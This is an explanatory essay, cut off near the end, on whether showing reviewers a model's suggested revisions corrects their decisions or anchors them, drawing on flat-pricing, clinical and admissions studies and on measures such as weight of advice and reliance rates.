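# Model-suggested revisions to human decisions: do they correct the reviewer or anchor them?

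## What does it mean to show a reviewer the revisions a model suggests?

Decision-support tools are programs that help people make judgments, such as what a house is worth, whether a biopsy shows cancer, or how good a submitted paper is. Many show the computer's answer from the start. Others let the person decide alone first, then show which of those decisions a learned model (a program fitted to data) would change. The person can then revise those decisions or keep them.

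Experimental psychology has an older version of this arrangement, the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers extended the framework from human advisors to AI, with a surge of studies around 2020.

A reviewer who changes a decision after seeing a model's suggestion may have spotted a mistake, or may have moved towards the suggested number because it was on the screen. It is hard to tell which, because the record shows only the old number and the new one.

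### Thirty flats

*(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a reviewer estimates the prices of thirty flats on the Upper West Side of New York. The reviewer sees a short list of facts about each flat. One listing gives one bedroom, one bathroom, 702 square feet, a maintenance fee of $443 a month, 28 days on the market, and the distances to the nearest subway station and school. The reviewer first prices each flat without help, and these thirty prices are the initial decisions.

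Now the program runs the same thirty lists of facts through a learned model and compares the model's figures with the reviewer's. Suppose the reviewer estimated flat 12 at $900,000 and the model's figure is $1.3 million. The tool's designer has to choose how large a gap must be before the tool shows it. The price model that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues fitted missed the true listing price by $143,200 on average, so a tool that flagged every gap of $100,000 or more would flag many flats where the error was the model's.

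The reviewer then reaches a summary page that shows the decisions before they become final. It might list all thirty flats in order of price, with the flagged ones in colour. Flat 12 has a suggested revision from $900,000 to $1.3 million, which the reviewer can accept or refuse. The reviewer keeps some prices, changes others, perhaps chooses a price halfway between the original and the suggestion for a few, and submits the list.

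A suggestion doesn't have to include a number. In one version of the flat-price task, the model picked out pairs of flats that the reviewer had probably put in the wrong order and prompted the reviewer to look at both again, without explaining why. The reviewer did all the repricing, but the model still influenced the revisions by choosing which flats the reviewer reconsidered.

### Why a finished decision may need correcting

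A second look is worth the time only if it could remove errors from first decisions. Some of those errors come from noise, meaning variation in judgments of the same case.

In August 2000, Lundström and Gustafsson gave 24 property valuers in Stockholm the same file on a central office building, allowed them three weeks to value it, and told them not to confer (*Valuation variation*, 2006). Twenty returned a figure, and only 11 of the 20 came within 10% of the group's average. Rents were rising fast, and differing assumptions about market rent accounted for three quarters of the spread. Valuers agreed much more closely in calmer markets, with all 18 participants in 2001 and 15 of 16 in 2005 coming within 10% of the average, though some had done the exercise before, which may have helped. The amount of noise in these judgments seems to depend on how unsettled the question is, so a tool that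 removes a lot of it in one market may remove little in another.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists assessed the same biopsy samples at different times. The two sets of assessments had a correlation of only 0.61, where perfect consistency would give 1.

A decision can also be influenced by the one just before it. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied US asylum courts, which assign cases to judges at random within each court. A judge who had just granted asylum was up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse the next applicant. They estimated that the order of cases alone reversed about 2% of decisions. They favoured the explanation that people expect a streak to end sooner than it would by chance, though they could not rule out that a strong case makes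 the next one look weaker. A reviewer who has just priced three penthouses may price the next, ordinary flat too low. The order of the flats does not affect a model that prices each one separately.

### Four kinds of model

Which of these errors a suggested revision can put right depends on what its model learned to predict.

The obvious choice is a model that predicts the correct answer. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues fitted one to the facts and prices of flats outside the thirty, and it accounted for about 86% of the variation in price. Such a model can correct any kind of error, including one that every reviewer makes, as long as correct answers are available to fit it to. But it can't take into account anything missing from its list of facts, such as a fine view or a damp wall. The "correct answer" here is also the listing price, so the model moves reviewers towards what sellers asked, which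 may differ from what buyers paid.

A second kind predicts the typical human decision. For this, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed people 1,000 pairs of flats, had twenty people judge each pair, and fitted a model to the majority's view of which flat was dearer. It can legitimately correct a reviewer's personal slips, the prices that hardly anyone else would give, and it needs no correct answers at all. It cannot correct an error that most people share, since it has learned that error too. Its predictions matched the majority's view in 98.4% of pairs but the true order of prices in only 88.5%. In about one pair in nine, then, a reviewer who fell into line with the crowd would be falling into line with a mistake. (The tool gave priority to the pairs on which the model was most confident, where it did better.)

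A model can also predict this reviewer's own decisions by learning habits from their past estimates, such as how much they add per square foot or subtract for a high monthly fee. If the reviewer's estimate for flat 17 is $200,000 below what those habits imply, they may have mistyped, been tired, or priced it too low because they had just seen the penthouses. The model can correct only departures from the reviewer's own standard. If the reviewer underprices everything by a fifth, the model will too. It also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate exception, and thirty estimates are not much data for learning a reviewer's habits.

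The last kind is a language model, trained on general text, that criticises the reasons given for a decision. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, deployed one for ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the program posted comments on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The program did not receive the reviewer's scores, and the reviewer could ignore the comments. A tool like this would need the reviewer's written reasons about the flats. If the reviewer wrote "far from the subway", it could point to the line in the listing that gives the distance as 0.12 miles. It can legitimately correct overlooked facts and missing reasons. A language model can also name a price, but it is then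 being used as a price model, and its figure doesn't deserve much weight until someone has measured its errors on flats with known prices.

The summary page may not show these differences. A "$1.3 million" with no explanation might be what similar flats cost, what most people would guess, or what the same reviewer would have answered on a better day. How far the reviewer should move toward that figure depends on which it is.

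### Anchoring and its neighbours

The term anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the value in front of them and adjust, but usually adjust too little.

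The wheel demonstrates anchoring clearly because its number carried no information about Africa. A price model's figure does carry information about flats, so some movement towards it is reasonable. For suggested revisions, anchoring is the part of the movement that comes from having seen the value and goes beyond what its information justifies. Suppose a bug made the tool display flat 11's figure beside flat 12. If the reviewer knew about the bug and still moved towards that figure, all of the movement would be anchoring.

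People can also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few terms and stayed too close to their partial result. Similarly, a reviewer self-anchors by staying too close to their own initial decision when new information arrives. Suppose the reviewer knows that the model's errors are usually half the size of their own. If they see the model's suggestion of $1.3 million for flat 12 and move only from $900,000 to $950,000, they have moved too little.

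Researchers do not agree that anchoring causes such small adjustments. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* offers another explanation, compatible with anchoring, which is that people know their own reasons but not the advisor's, so their own view looks better supported. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* challenges the anchoring account more directly. People undervalue advice even when they receive it before seeing the task, when they have no initial decision to anchor on. They also often ignore advice altogether and sometimes adopt it completely, which looks more like choosing between two opinions than adjusting too little from one. It is therefore safest to use "self-anchoring" as a name for the behaviour without assuming its cause.

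Automation bias is too much trust in the machine. The reviewer accepts its suggestions without enough checking, or misses errors it doesn't flag. In the first case, the reviewer might click "accept" down the whole list. As an example of the second, suppose the reviewer typed $60,000 for flat 9 instead of $600,000, and the tool leaves the flat off the list because it compares only flats above $100,000. A reviewer who assumes the unflagged flats have been checked will submit the typing error. Anchoring cannot explain this mistake, because the tool suggested no number for flat 9.

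The literature does not always distinguish anchoring from automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, uses one measure for both. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) separates anchoring, the weight of a strong first impression, from automation bias, a general preference for automation that leads people to overlook mistakes. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiding the model's number might weaken an anchor, but it would not help a reviewer who assumes the list of suggested revisions is complete.

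Over-reliance and under-reliance describe outcomes without specifying their cause. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) draws on the research it reviews to define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. Suppose flat 20 is listed at $820,000, the reviewer first said $800,000, and the model suggests $1.1 million. Changing to $1.1 million is over-reliance. If flat 12 is listed at $1.3 million and the model's figure is correct, keeping an answer of $900,000 is under-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the reviewer and the model already agree, nobody can infer either kind of reliance from the final answer.

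These labels depend on hindsight. By this definition, a reviewer who accepts a wrong figure from a model has over-relied on it, even though accepting the figure may have been sensible because the model is nearly always right.

### Correction or anchor?

The case for correction rests mainly on that last possibility. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that a model's estimate is information, and that it is reasonable to give it weight because of its stated accuracy. Following the model will sometimes make a decision worse, because the model is sometimes wrong, but that does not prove the person was biased. Collins also argues that people more often give good advice too little weight than too much.

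Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put the case for anchoring, and they give it a mathematical form. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether flat 12 costs more than $1 million. The odds that a person settles on are a product of three terms:

odds of yes = (evidence from the flat)^α × (evidence from the model's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

With all three exponents at 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Anchoring means β is above 1. Suppose the prior odds are even, the reviewer's reading of the listing favours "yes" by 4 to 1, and the model says "no". If the model is right three times in four, its output counts 3 to 1 against "yes". An unbiased reviewer ends with odds of 4/3 and narrowly stays with "yes". With β at 2, the model's evidence counts 9 to 1 against, the odds fall to 4/9, and the reviewer switches. A β below 1 means the reviewer gives the model's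 evidence too little weight. If the listing favoured "yes" by only 2 to 1, the unbiased odds would be 2/3 and the reviewer ought to switch, but with β at one half the odds are about 1.15 and the reviewer stays with "yes".

The formula treats the flat and the model's output as separate pieces of evidence, which is doubtful in this case because the price model uses the same square footage and monthly fee that the reviewer has already considered. Part of the model's suggestion therefore repeats what the reviewer knew, and even a β of 1 counts that part twice.

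Both accounts predict that a reviewer will move towards a correct suggestion and set a more accurate price, so correct suggestions cannot show which account is right, however much accuracy rises. The accounts make different predictions when the suggestion is wrong. On the correction account, reviewers keep their own price where the listing gives them grounds to, and move towards the suggestion mainly on flats where they had little information and the model's record was good. On the anchoring account, reviewers move towards the wrong figure even where the listing contradicts it, and would move somewhat towards a figure they knew was worthless.

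Rastogi and colleagues had in mind people who see the model's output from the start. But the reviewer of the thirty flats has already written down a price, so two anchors, $900,000 and $1.3 million, may be pulling the final estimate in opposite directions. A reviewer who settles on a sensible figure between them may have weighed the evidence well, or may have been anchored by both numbers.

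## How can a study tell a corrected decision from an anchored one?

To tell correction from anchoring, a researcher has to compare how far the reviewer moved with how far the reviewer should have moved. Both require a record of the reviewer's initial decision. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review collected one before showing the advice.

### How far should a price move?

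For numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from initial decision to suggestion that the reviewer moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (suggestion − initial)

Suppose the reviewer prices a flat at $900,000, sees a suggestion of $1,000,000 and settles on $950,000. The reviewer has closed half of the $100,000 gap, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the suggestion, and 1 means they adopted it.

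Meeting halfway sounds fair, but whether it is sensible depends on whose estimates are better. Suppose that the reviewer's errors and the model's both average out to zero, and that knowing one error tells you nothing about the other. Write σ_h for the typical size (standard deviation) of the reviewer's error and σ_m for the model's. If the reviewer gives the suggestion a weight of w, the variance of the final error is (1 − w)²σ_h² + w²σ_m², which is smallest when

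w = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_m²)

Suppose the reviewer's error is 20 per cent of the price and the model's is 10. The best weight on the model's suggestion is then 400/500, or 0.8, and the final error is about 9. A reviewer who moves only halfway ends with an error of about 11, which is far better than 20 but slightly worse than copying the model. This reviewer's decision has improved a lot, even though they moved too little. So the weight near 0.5 that *Stuck on Suggestions* reports for pathologists can't show on its own that the model pulled them too far.

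Because the reviewer and the price model work from the same facts, their errors will probably overlap. If ρ is the correlation between them, the best weight becomes

w = (σ_h² − ρσ_hσ_m) / (σ_h² + σ_m² − 2ρσ_hσ_m)

If the reviewer's error is 20 and the model's is 10, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the best weight on the model from 0.8 to 1, so the reviewer should copy the model. If the error sizes are swapped, the same correlation lowers the best weight from 0.2 to 0, so the reviewer should ignore the model. Correlation shifts the best weight toward whichever of the two is more accurate. When they are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5, but averaging removes less error than it would if their errors were uncorrelated.

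The weight of advice has limits even when researchers know both errors. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under what influence* that it doesn't separate changes that improved a decision from changes that made it worse, and that it is informative only for numerical decisions. It can also take extreme values when the reviewer's first figure is close to the suggested one. A reviewer who starts at $900,000, sees a suggestion of $905,000 and ends at $930,000 has a weight of 6. Averages can also hide how a reviewer uses suggestions, because one who copies half of them and ignores the rest has the same average weight as one who always moves halfway.

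### Blind acceptance can look like help or harm

With yes-or-no decisions there is no distance to measure, so researchers count helpful switches, from a wrong decision to a right one, and harmful switches, from a right decision to a wrong one.

Suppose a reviewer judges whether each of 100 flats costs more than $1 million and gets 70 right. A model whose errors are independent of the reviewer's gets 80 right. The model is right on 24 of the reviewer's 30 mistakes and wrong on 14 of the reviewer's 70 correct answers, so they disagree on 38 flats. The reviewer cannot tell which of the model's suggestions are right and accepts half of them at random. This corrects 12 errors and introduces 7 new ones, which raises the reviewer's score to 75.

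If the model is instead right on only 60 cases, it is right on 18 of the reviewer's mistakes and wrong on 28 of the reviewer's correct answers. Following its suggestions by coin flip then corrects 9 errors and introduces 14, so the number of correct answers falls to 65.

If a reviewer accepts a random share of the suggestions that differ from their own decisions, their accuracy moves that same share of the way toward the model's. The same behavior therefore raises accuracy when the model is better than the reviewer and lowers it when the model is worse. A gain in accuracy may show only that the model was better, and doesn't prove that the reviewer could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

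Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a similar result for people who see the suggestion from the start. If they can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones and follow a share A of them, their expected accuracy is

A × (model's accuracy) + (1 − A) × (1 − model's accuracy)

If a model is right 80% of the time on two-option decisions, reviewers who follow 90% of its suggestions instead of 50%, without judging which are right, raise their accuracy from 50% to 74%. A new interface that only made people more compliant would therefore look like a great success, even though those people can't be expected to do better than the model. A reviewer who tosses a coin to choose between their own answer and the model's can't be expected to beat the more accurate of the two either, so a human-model team that reliably does has probably used some real judgment.

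*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to a model's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations made people follow the advice more, but this effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the rise in appropriate reliance does not show that people became better at telling the two apart.

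### The two reliance rates

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two rates for telling correction from anchoring. Relative AI reliance is how often reviewers switch to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the suggestion was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep the right answer when they were initially right and the suggestion was wrong. Both rates exclude cases where the reviewer and the model initially agreed.

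With the better model, the coin-tossing reviewer accepts 12 of 24 right suggestions and resists 7 of 14 wrong ones. With the worse model, the counts are 9 of 18 and 14 of 28. Both rates are 50% with either model, even though accuracy changes with the model's quality. A more stubborn reviewer who accepts 30% of suggestions at random would accept 30% of the right ones and resist 70% of the wrong ones. The two rates always add up to about 100% when a reviewer accepts suggestions blindly, and the sum is higher when the reviewer can tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

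In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The model advising them was a support vector machine, a much older kind of program than today's language models. It was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half. Participants who saw only the model's verdicts accepted 29.6% of right suggestions and resisted 71.9% of wrong ones. The researchers took the higher figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants also refused 70.4% of right suggestions, nearly the same rate, so they were mostly refusing advice whether it was right or wrong.

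Highlighting the words behind the model's verdict raised the rate for right suggestions to 38.9%, a borderline result (p = 0.05). The rate for wrong ones fell to 69.5%, but chance could easily explain that difference. This looks like a little real discernment. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why a study should report both rates. People who saw explanations with examples accepted right advice more often than people who saw explanations without them, but they also resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

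*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians decided first and then saw a suggestion. The table compares rates calculated from four of these studies with those for the hotel reviews and the coin-tossing reviewer. It shows the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted (100% minus relative self-reliance), so that it is easy to compare with the share of correct suggestions they accepted.

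| Task | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Person alone | Model alone | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, better model | 50% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Coin toss, worse model | 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Hotel reviews, no explanation | 30% | 28% | 56% | 50% | 54% |
| Knee MRI | 16% | 9% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 41% | 14% | 59% | 70% | 66% |
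| Spinal X-rays | 81% | 10% | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 36% | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The ECG and X-ray groups improved by similar amounts, 7 and 9 points, but for different reasons. The ECG model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so even random acceptance would have helped them. The X-ray model was slightly less accurate than the clinicians, so random acceptance would not have helped at all. The clinicians must have gained from judging the suggestions, from looking again, or from both. (There were only seven of them.)

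In the ECG counts, the model's errors also overlapped with the clinicians'. The model was wrong on 49% of the cases that clinicians first got wrong, but on only 17% of those they first got right. If the errors had been independent, the two figures would have been the same. The model therefore had less chance to correct the clinicians than its overall accuracy suggests.

Even if reviewers accept right suggestions much more often than wrong ones, they may not be evaluating them critically, because the two kinds of suggestion come from different cases. People are often less sure of the answers they get wrong, so a reviewer who gives way whenever they feel unsure, without looking critically at the suggestion, will accept more right suggestions than wrong ones. Knowing where your own judgment is weak is useful, but it is a different skill from spotting a bad suggestion, and it doesn't protect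 you when the model is wrong on a hard case.

### Measuring influence

Campagner and colleagues' earlier paper, *Under what influence*, applies many more measures to four of these clinical settings: MRI, ECG, X-ray and endoscopy. It reports 330 clinicians, though the groups it describes add up to 314 people. About 12,000 of its more than 15,000 decisions come from endoscopy, so the overall results mostly reflect that setting.

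The simplest measures count how often reviewers change their decisions after seeing a model's suggestion. Clinicians' final decisions agreed with the model 79% of the time, but clinicians changed their minds after only 8% of suggestions, so most of the agreement existed before they saw the model's output. About 69% of the changes were for the better.

Two further measures are ratios of odds. If clinicians accept a wrong suggestions and refuse k wrong suggestions in N decisions, then

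automation bias = [a / (N − a)] / [k / (N − k)]

The self-anchoring measure has the same form, but replaces a with correct suggestions refused and k with correct suggestions accepted. Values well above 1 count as evidence of bias. Across the four settings, automation bias was 0.19 and self-anchoring was 2.0, so clinicians refused correct suggestions about twice as often as they accepted them. Self-anchoring was 6.94 for MRI but only 0.20 for X-rays. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the main problem in three of the four settings was people sticking to their own answers.

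That description seems right, but the two ratios are not independent findings. A reviewer who accepts one suggestion in four at random will score about 3 on self-anchoring and about a third on automation bias. High self-anchoring with low automation bias may just mean people rarely change their minds. The threshold of 1 is also lenient, since a reviewer can accept 40% of wrong suggestions and still show no "automation bias".

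The influence index measures how much more the reviewer agrees with the model after seeing its suggestion, adjusted for chance agreement. It was 0.14 overall and highest for X-rays, at 0.27. The overall figure for MRI was zero, which is hard to reconcile with the positive figures for every subgroup in the same study. The index measures persuasion, because it counts movement towards wrong suggestions as well as right ones.

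The most ambitious measure, appropriate influence, compares the share of cases in which the clinician responded well with the share expected if the clinician's and the model's decisions were unrelated and confidence rose or fell at random. Responding well includes accepting a right suggestion, refusing a wrong one, or becoming more confident when both were right. The overall result was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. However, cases in which the clinician was already certain of a right answer earn no credit, because confidence can't rise any further. These cases may account for some of the poor score.

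Campagner and colleagues present the four studies as illustrations of their method. They did not correct for testing many measures at once, and most of the models were simulated. In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini nevertheless propose using an appropriate-reliance metric in system development, clinician training and regulatory evaluation. Any such score would be better reported with the plain counts of helpful and harmful switches, so that readers can see what produced it.

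### The comparisons a study needs

These measures describe what changed, but they can't show that the suggestion caused it, because people also change their minds when they look again. In the X-ray counts, clinicians changed 69 decisions. In 26 of those, they moved away from an answer that the model shared, so they can't have been following the suggestion. In the endoscopy study, clinicians watched each clip a second time with the model's markings on it, so part of any improvement may come from the second viewing.

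A re-review control separates the effect of the suggestion from the effect of a second look. Reviewers in the control group look at their decisions again with no suggestion, and only improvement beyond theirs counts as an effect of the suggestion. Ideally, a study has two such groups, one that chooses which cases to re-review and one that re-reviews exactly the cases the model would have flagged. The difference between their results shows how much the model helps just by pointing to the right cases.

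People who know that a suggestion is coming may also put less effort into their initial decisions. The suggestion would then seem to correct errors that it had indirectly caused. To detect this, a study can compare their initial decisions with those of a separate group that never expects AI help.

Deliberately wrong suggestions test whether people can refuse bad advice. A good model makes few natural errors, and they tend to fall on hard cases, so a researcher who studies only those can't separate the effect of a bad suggestion from that of a hard case. Planting errors in randomly chosen cases avoids this problem. In a study of price estimates, the researcher could show some reviewers a figure $100,000 closer to the true price than their own estimate, and others a figure $100,000 further away. If both groups move equally far toward the figure they see, they aren't telling good suggestions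 from bad. A number openly labelled as random is a purer test of anchoring, because it gives reviewers no information about the price.

Finally, the study should report how the model does alone on the same cases. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether people who improved with the model's help still did worse than the model alone, as the ECG clinicians did when they finished at 66% with a model that scored 70%. Each additional group needs more participants, and small studies seldom have any to spare.

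Even with all these groups, asking people to record an initial decision could create some of the stubbornness the study measures. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on that decision.

### Is following good advice a bias?

The choice of comparison matters most in the dispute over whether following a model should count as anchoring. Collins objects to the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, who showed online workers a model's prediction and asked them to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which it had that accuracy. In the test, they reversed eight of the model's predictions, lowering its accuracy to 58%. Workers with more time were more likely to reject the reversed predictions, which Rastogi and colleagues interpreted as a reduction in anchoring.

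Collins objects that the workers had good reason to trust the stated accuracy, and the arithmetic supports this objection. If a model is right 85% of the time, its prediction of "fail" favours a fail by about 5.7 to 1. A worker whose own reading of the student's record favours a pass by 4 to 1 should therefore switch. The true accuracy was 58%, which the worker had no way to know. At that accuracy, the same prediction favours a fail by only about 1.4 to 1, so the worker should keep predicting a pass.

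In a second experiment, when the model was wrong, people working without it were more accurate than people who had it. Rastogi and colleagues took this as further evidence of anchoring. But as Collins says, people with the model could have matched the unaided group on those cases only by ignoring it completely, and they did better than that group when the model was right. Collins argues that people more often undervalue good advice, citing his reanalysis of data from an earlier forecasting experiment. People who had chosen to use a model and could adjust its forecasts did no better than the unadjusted model in one condition and worse in another.

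A study can best tell a corrected decision from an anchored one by working out what the available information justified and comparing people's behaviour with that. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) does this by calculating what a rational decision-maker would achieve on the same task. It then separates the loss caused by following the model too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart.

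Collins's defence is weakest for this second kind of loss, because someone can follow a model at a sensible overall rate and still follow it on the wrong cases. In the second experiment, workers could see three facts that the model lacked, including how many hours the student studied. A worker who saw that a student studied hard had a specific reason to doubt a prediction of "fail". Following the model as readily in that case as in others would waste that information, even if trusting the model was a good policy overall. But it might not be anchoring. Collins points out that you can't tell from a record of agreement and disagreement whether people adjust too little or defer unless they see a clear reason not to.

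Showing reviewers a number they know to be worthless would establish whether anchoring happens, and Collins accepts that any trace of an irrelevant number in an answer is a fault. But this test would not show how much of the movement towards a useful suggestion is anchoring. To measure that, a study could give one group a price model with a typical error of 10 and another group a model with an error of 40, and tell each group its model's actual error. If the reviewers' own typical error is 20 and the errors are independent, the best weight for the suggestion is 0.8 with the first model and 0.2 with the second. Reviewers who moved halfway to the suggestion in both groups would be giving the better model too little weight and the worse one too much. A study that tested only one model would find only one of these faults.

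## Do people decide better when a model asks them to look again?

People sometimes decide better, depending on what information the model has and what counts as better. In the flat-price experiment, people's estimates moved closer to the listing prices when a model chose which flats they should reconsider, and much closer when it gave them a price. A study of university admissions shows only that adjusted decisions agreed more often with a committee. In a large peer-review trial, the reviews became clearer, but the verdicts on the papers did not measurably change.

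### Five ways to review thirty prices

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited 660 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, in late 2022, and kept the 643 who passed an attention check. The participants were members of the public, not estate agents. Each priced ten practice flats, seeing the real price after each one, then priced the thirty test flats without feedback. The researchers had already randomly assigned them to five groups, which differed only in how participants reviewed their estimates.

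One group went through the thirty flats again, one at a time, with no help. Another did the same with the price model's figure, rounded to the nearest $100,000, beside each flat. The remaining three groups saw fifteen pairs of flats and could change either price in a pair. One of these saw random pairs. Another saw pairs that a program picked because the reviewer had put them in a different order from most people. The last group saw pairs picked the same way, plus a message pointing out the disagreement.

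To find the clashes, the program formed all 435 possible pairs from the thirty flats. It used the model of typical human decisions to predict which flat in each pair most people would think more expensive, and sorted the pairs by how confident the model was. It then worked down the list and stopped at each pair the reviewer had ranked the other way round. For example, if a reviewer had priced flat A at $600,000 and flat B at $900,000, but the model was confident that most people would think A more expensive, that pair could come up. No flat came up in more than three pairs. The program took account of any prices the reviewer had already changed, but never used the true prices.

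| How people reviewed their estimates | Changed, of all 30 flats | Changed, of flats shown | Gain in accuracy | Gain in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, no help | 29% | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One by one, with the model's price | 67% | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| Random pairs | 29% | 44% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| Clashing pairs | 39% | 69% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| Clashing pairs, clash pointed out | 43% | 74% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

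The gain in accuracy is how much closer an estimate came, on average, to the flat's listing price, and the gain in agreement is how much closer it came to the average of everyone's estimates. Neither the group without help nor the group with random pairs improved reliably on either measure.

The two columns of update rates differ because people who reviewed pairs didn't see every flat again. The figures imply that someone with clashing pairs saw about 17 different flats, some more than once, and changed their decisions on about 12.

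### What a second look does by itself

People who reviewed their prices without help changed nearly nine of the thirty. The average change was about $65,000 across all thirty flats, or roughly $225,000 across the flats whose prices they changed. These revisions did not reliably improve their estimates. In this task, people who looked again without new information mostly replaced one noisy estimate with another.

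This group is the re-review control that many studies lack, and it rules out the second look as the reason other groups improved. It also shows that counting every changed price overstates the model's influence. People changed 67% of their prices when they could see the model's figure, but they would probably have changed about 29% anyway.

The experiment cannot show whether the extra movement was correction or anchoring. People who saw the model's price moved 65% of their estimates towards it, left 33% alone and moved 2% away. Nearly half of the estimates that moved towards the model's price ended exactly on it, so people copied the model on about three flats in ten. Their accuracy rose a lot, but accuracy also rises when people accept suggestions at random from a model more accurate than they are. Every price shown was the model's actual estimate, and nobody saw a deliberately wrong price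 or one they knew to be worthless. So the experiment shows that this group made better decisions, but not that they could tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

The gain in agreement adds little evidence that people decide better. As Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge, if thirty people all move towards the same number, they will agree more with each other whether or not the number is right.

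### Why the choice of pairs mattered

Seeing flats side by side made people's prices more accurate only when the program chose pairs where the reviewer had probably made a mistake. People shown random pairs changed 44% of the flats they saw, compared with 29% in the group that reviewed them one by one, though some flats came up in several pairs, which gave people more than one chance to change them. Their prices were no more accurate afterwards.

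Seeing the clashing pairs reduced people's dollar errors about a third as much as seeing the model's price, but it improved their ordering of the flats just as much. Before the review, people had put roughly a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order, and each of the three groups with a model's help removed about a fifth of those errors.

The difference in dollars probably comes from the general level of prices. People tended to price the flats too low. A model that estimates $1.3 million for a flat someone priced at $900,000 can correct that, and after thirty such estimates the reviewer has learned something about the whole market. A prompt to compare two flats shows only which one should cost more, and the order can be perfect even if every price is 20% too low.

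Pointing out the clash made no detectable difference. People who got the message changed their prices for 74% of the flats they saw, against 69% without it, and their accuracy improved slightly less. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suspect that the message was redundant because people could already guess what most others would think. The way the model priced flats supports this. It relied most on floor area, then on the monthly fee, so in many clashing pairs the reviewer must have given the larger flat the lower price, which is easy to spot when the two are side by side. But with only about 130 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of several thousand dollars per flat.

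The group that saw clashing pairs without a message is close to a control group asked to re-review only the cases the model would flag. It did as well as the group that got the message, so the benefit seems to have come from the model's choice of flats, and none of it from telling people what was wrong.

This result is also the experiment's best evidence that people can correct their own mistakes. The participants saw no suggested price, so none could have anchored them. They could still have taken the appearance of a pair as a hint that something was wrong with it, and their own price for one flat might have influenced their decision about the other. But people shown random pairs also saw their own two prices, and they did not improve.

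The aid that picked the pairs had learned only what most people think, so it will probably improve accuracy only where most people are right. The extra agreement may also mean that minority views are lost.

Some features of the set-up limit how far the results generalize. Participants learned from the instructions at the start that they could change their estimates later, so they may have put less care into the first round than a professional would. This applied equally to all five groups, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them, but it may have left more errors to correct. Reviewing flats in pairs also took longer than reviewing them one by one. When participants saw clashing pairs with no message, the review took longer than the original pricing.

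Two pilot studies had less encouraging results. In one, people saw all their estimates on a single page, sorted by price, and did no better than people who reviewed them one by one or in random pairs. In the other, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a model that was right only 58% of the time. The advice made people agree more on some cases and less on others, often because it led them to change a correct first answer.

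### Adjusting decisions without asking the reviewer

A program can also revise finished decisions without showing the revisions to anyone. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, tried this on 26,174 decisions by 117 academics who rated applicants to a graduate programme at a large US university. They looked for the same kind of error as in the asylum courts, where one decision influences the next. They call it anchoring, although the anchor is the reviewer's own recent decisions, not a number someone else supplied.

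Echterhoff and colleagues trained a support vector machine classifier to predict the admissions committee's final decision from 305 facts about each applicant, such as grades. Its predictions matched the committee's decisions 98% of the time, and it had no information about the order in which reviewers read the files. When a reviewer had not said yes to anyone for a long time, the classifier gave less support to the reviewer's next decision. The researchers took this as a sign that the run of refusals had affected the reviewer's judgment.

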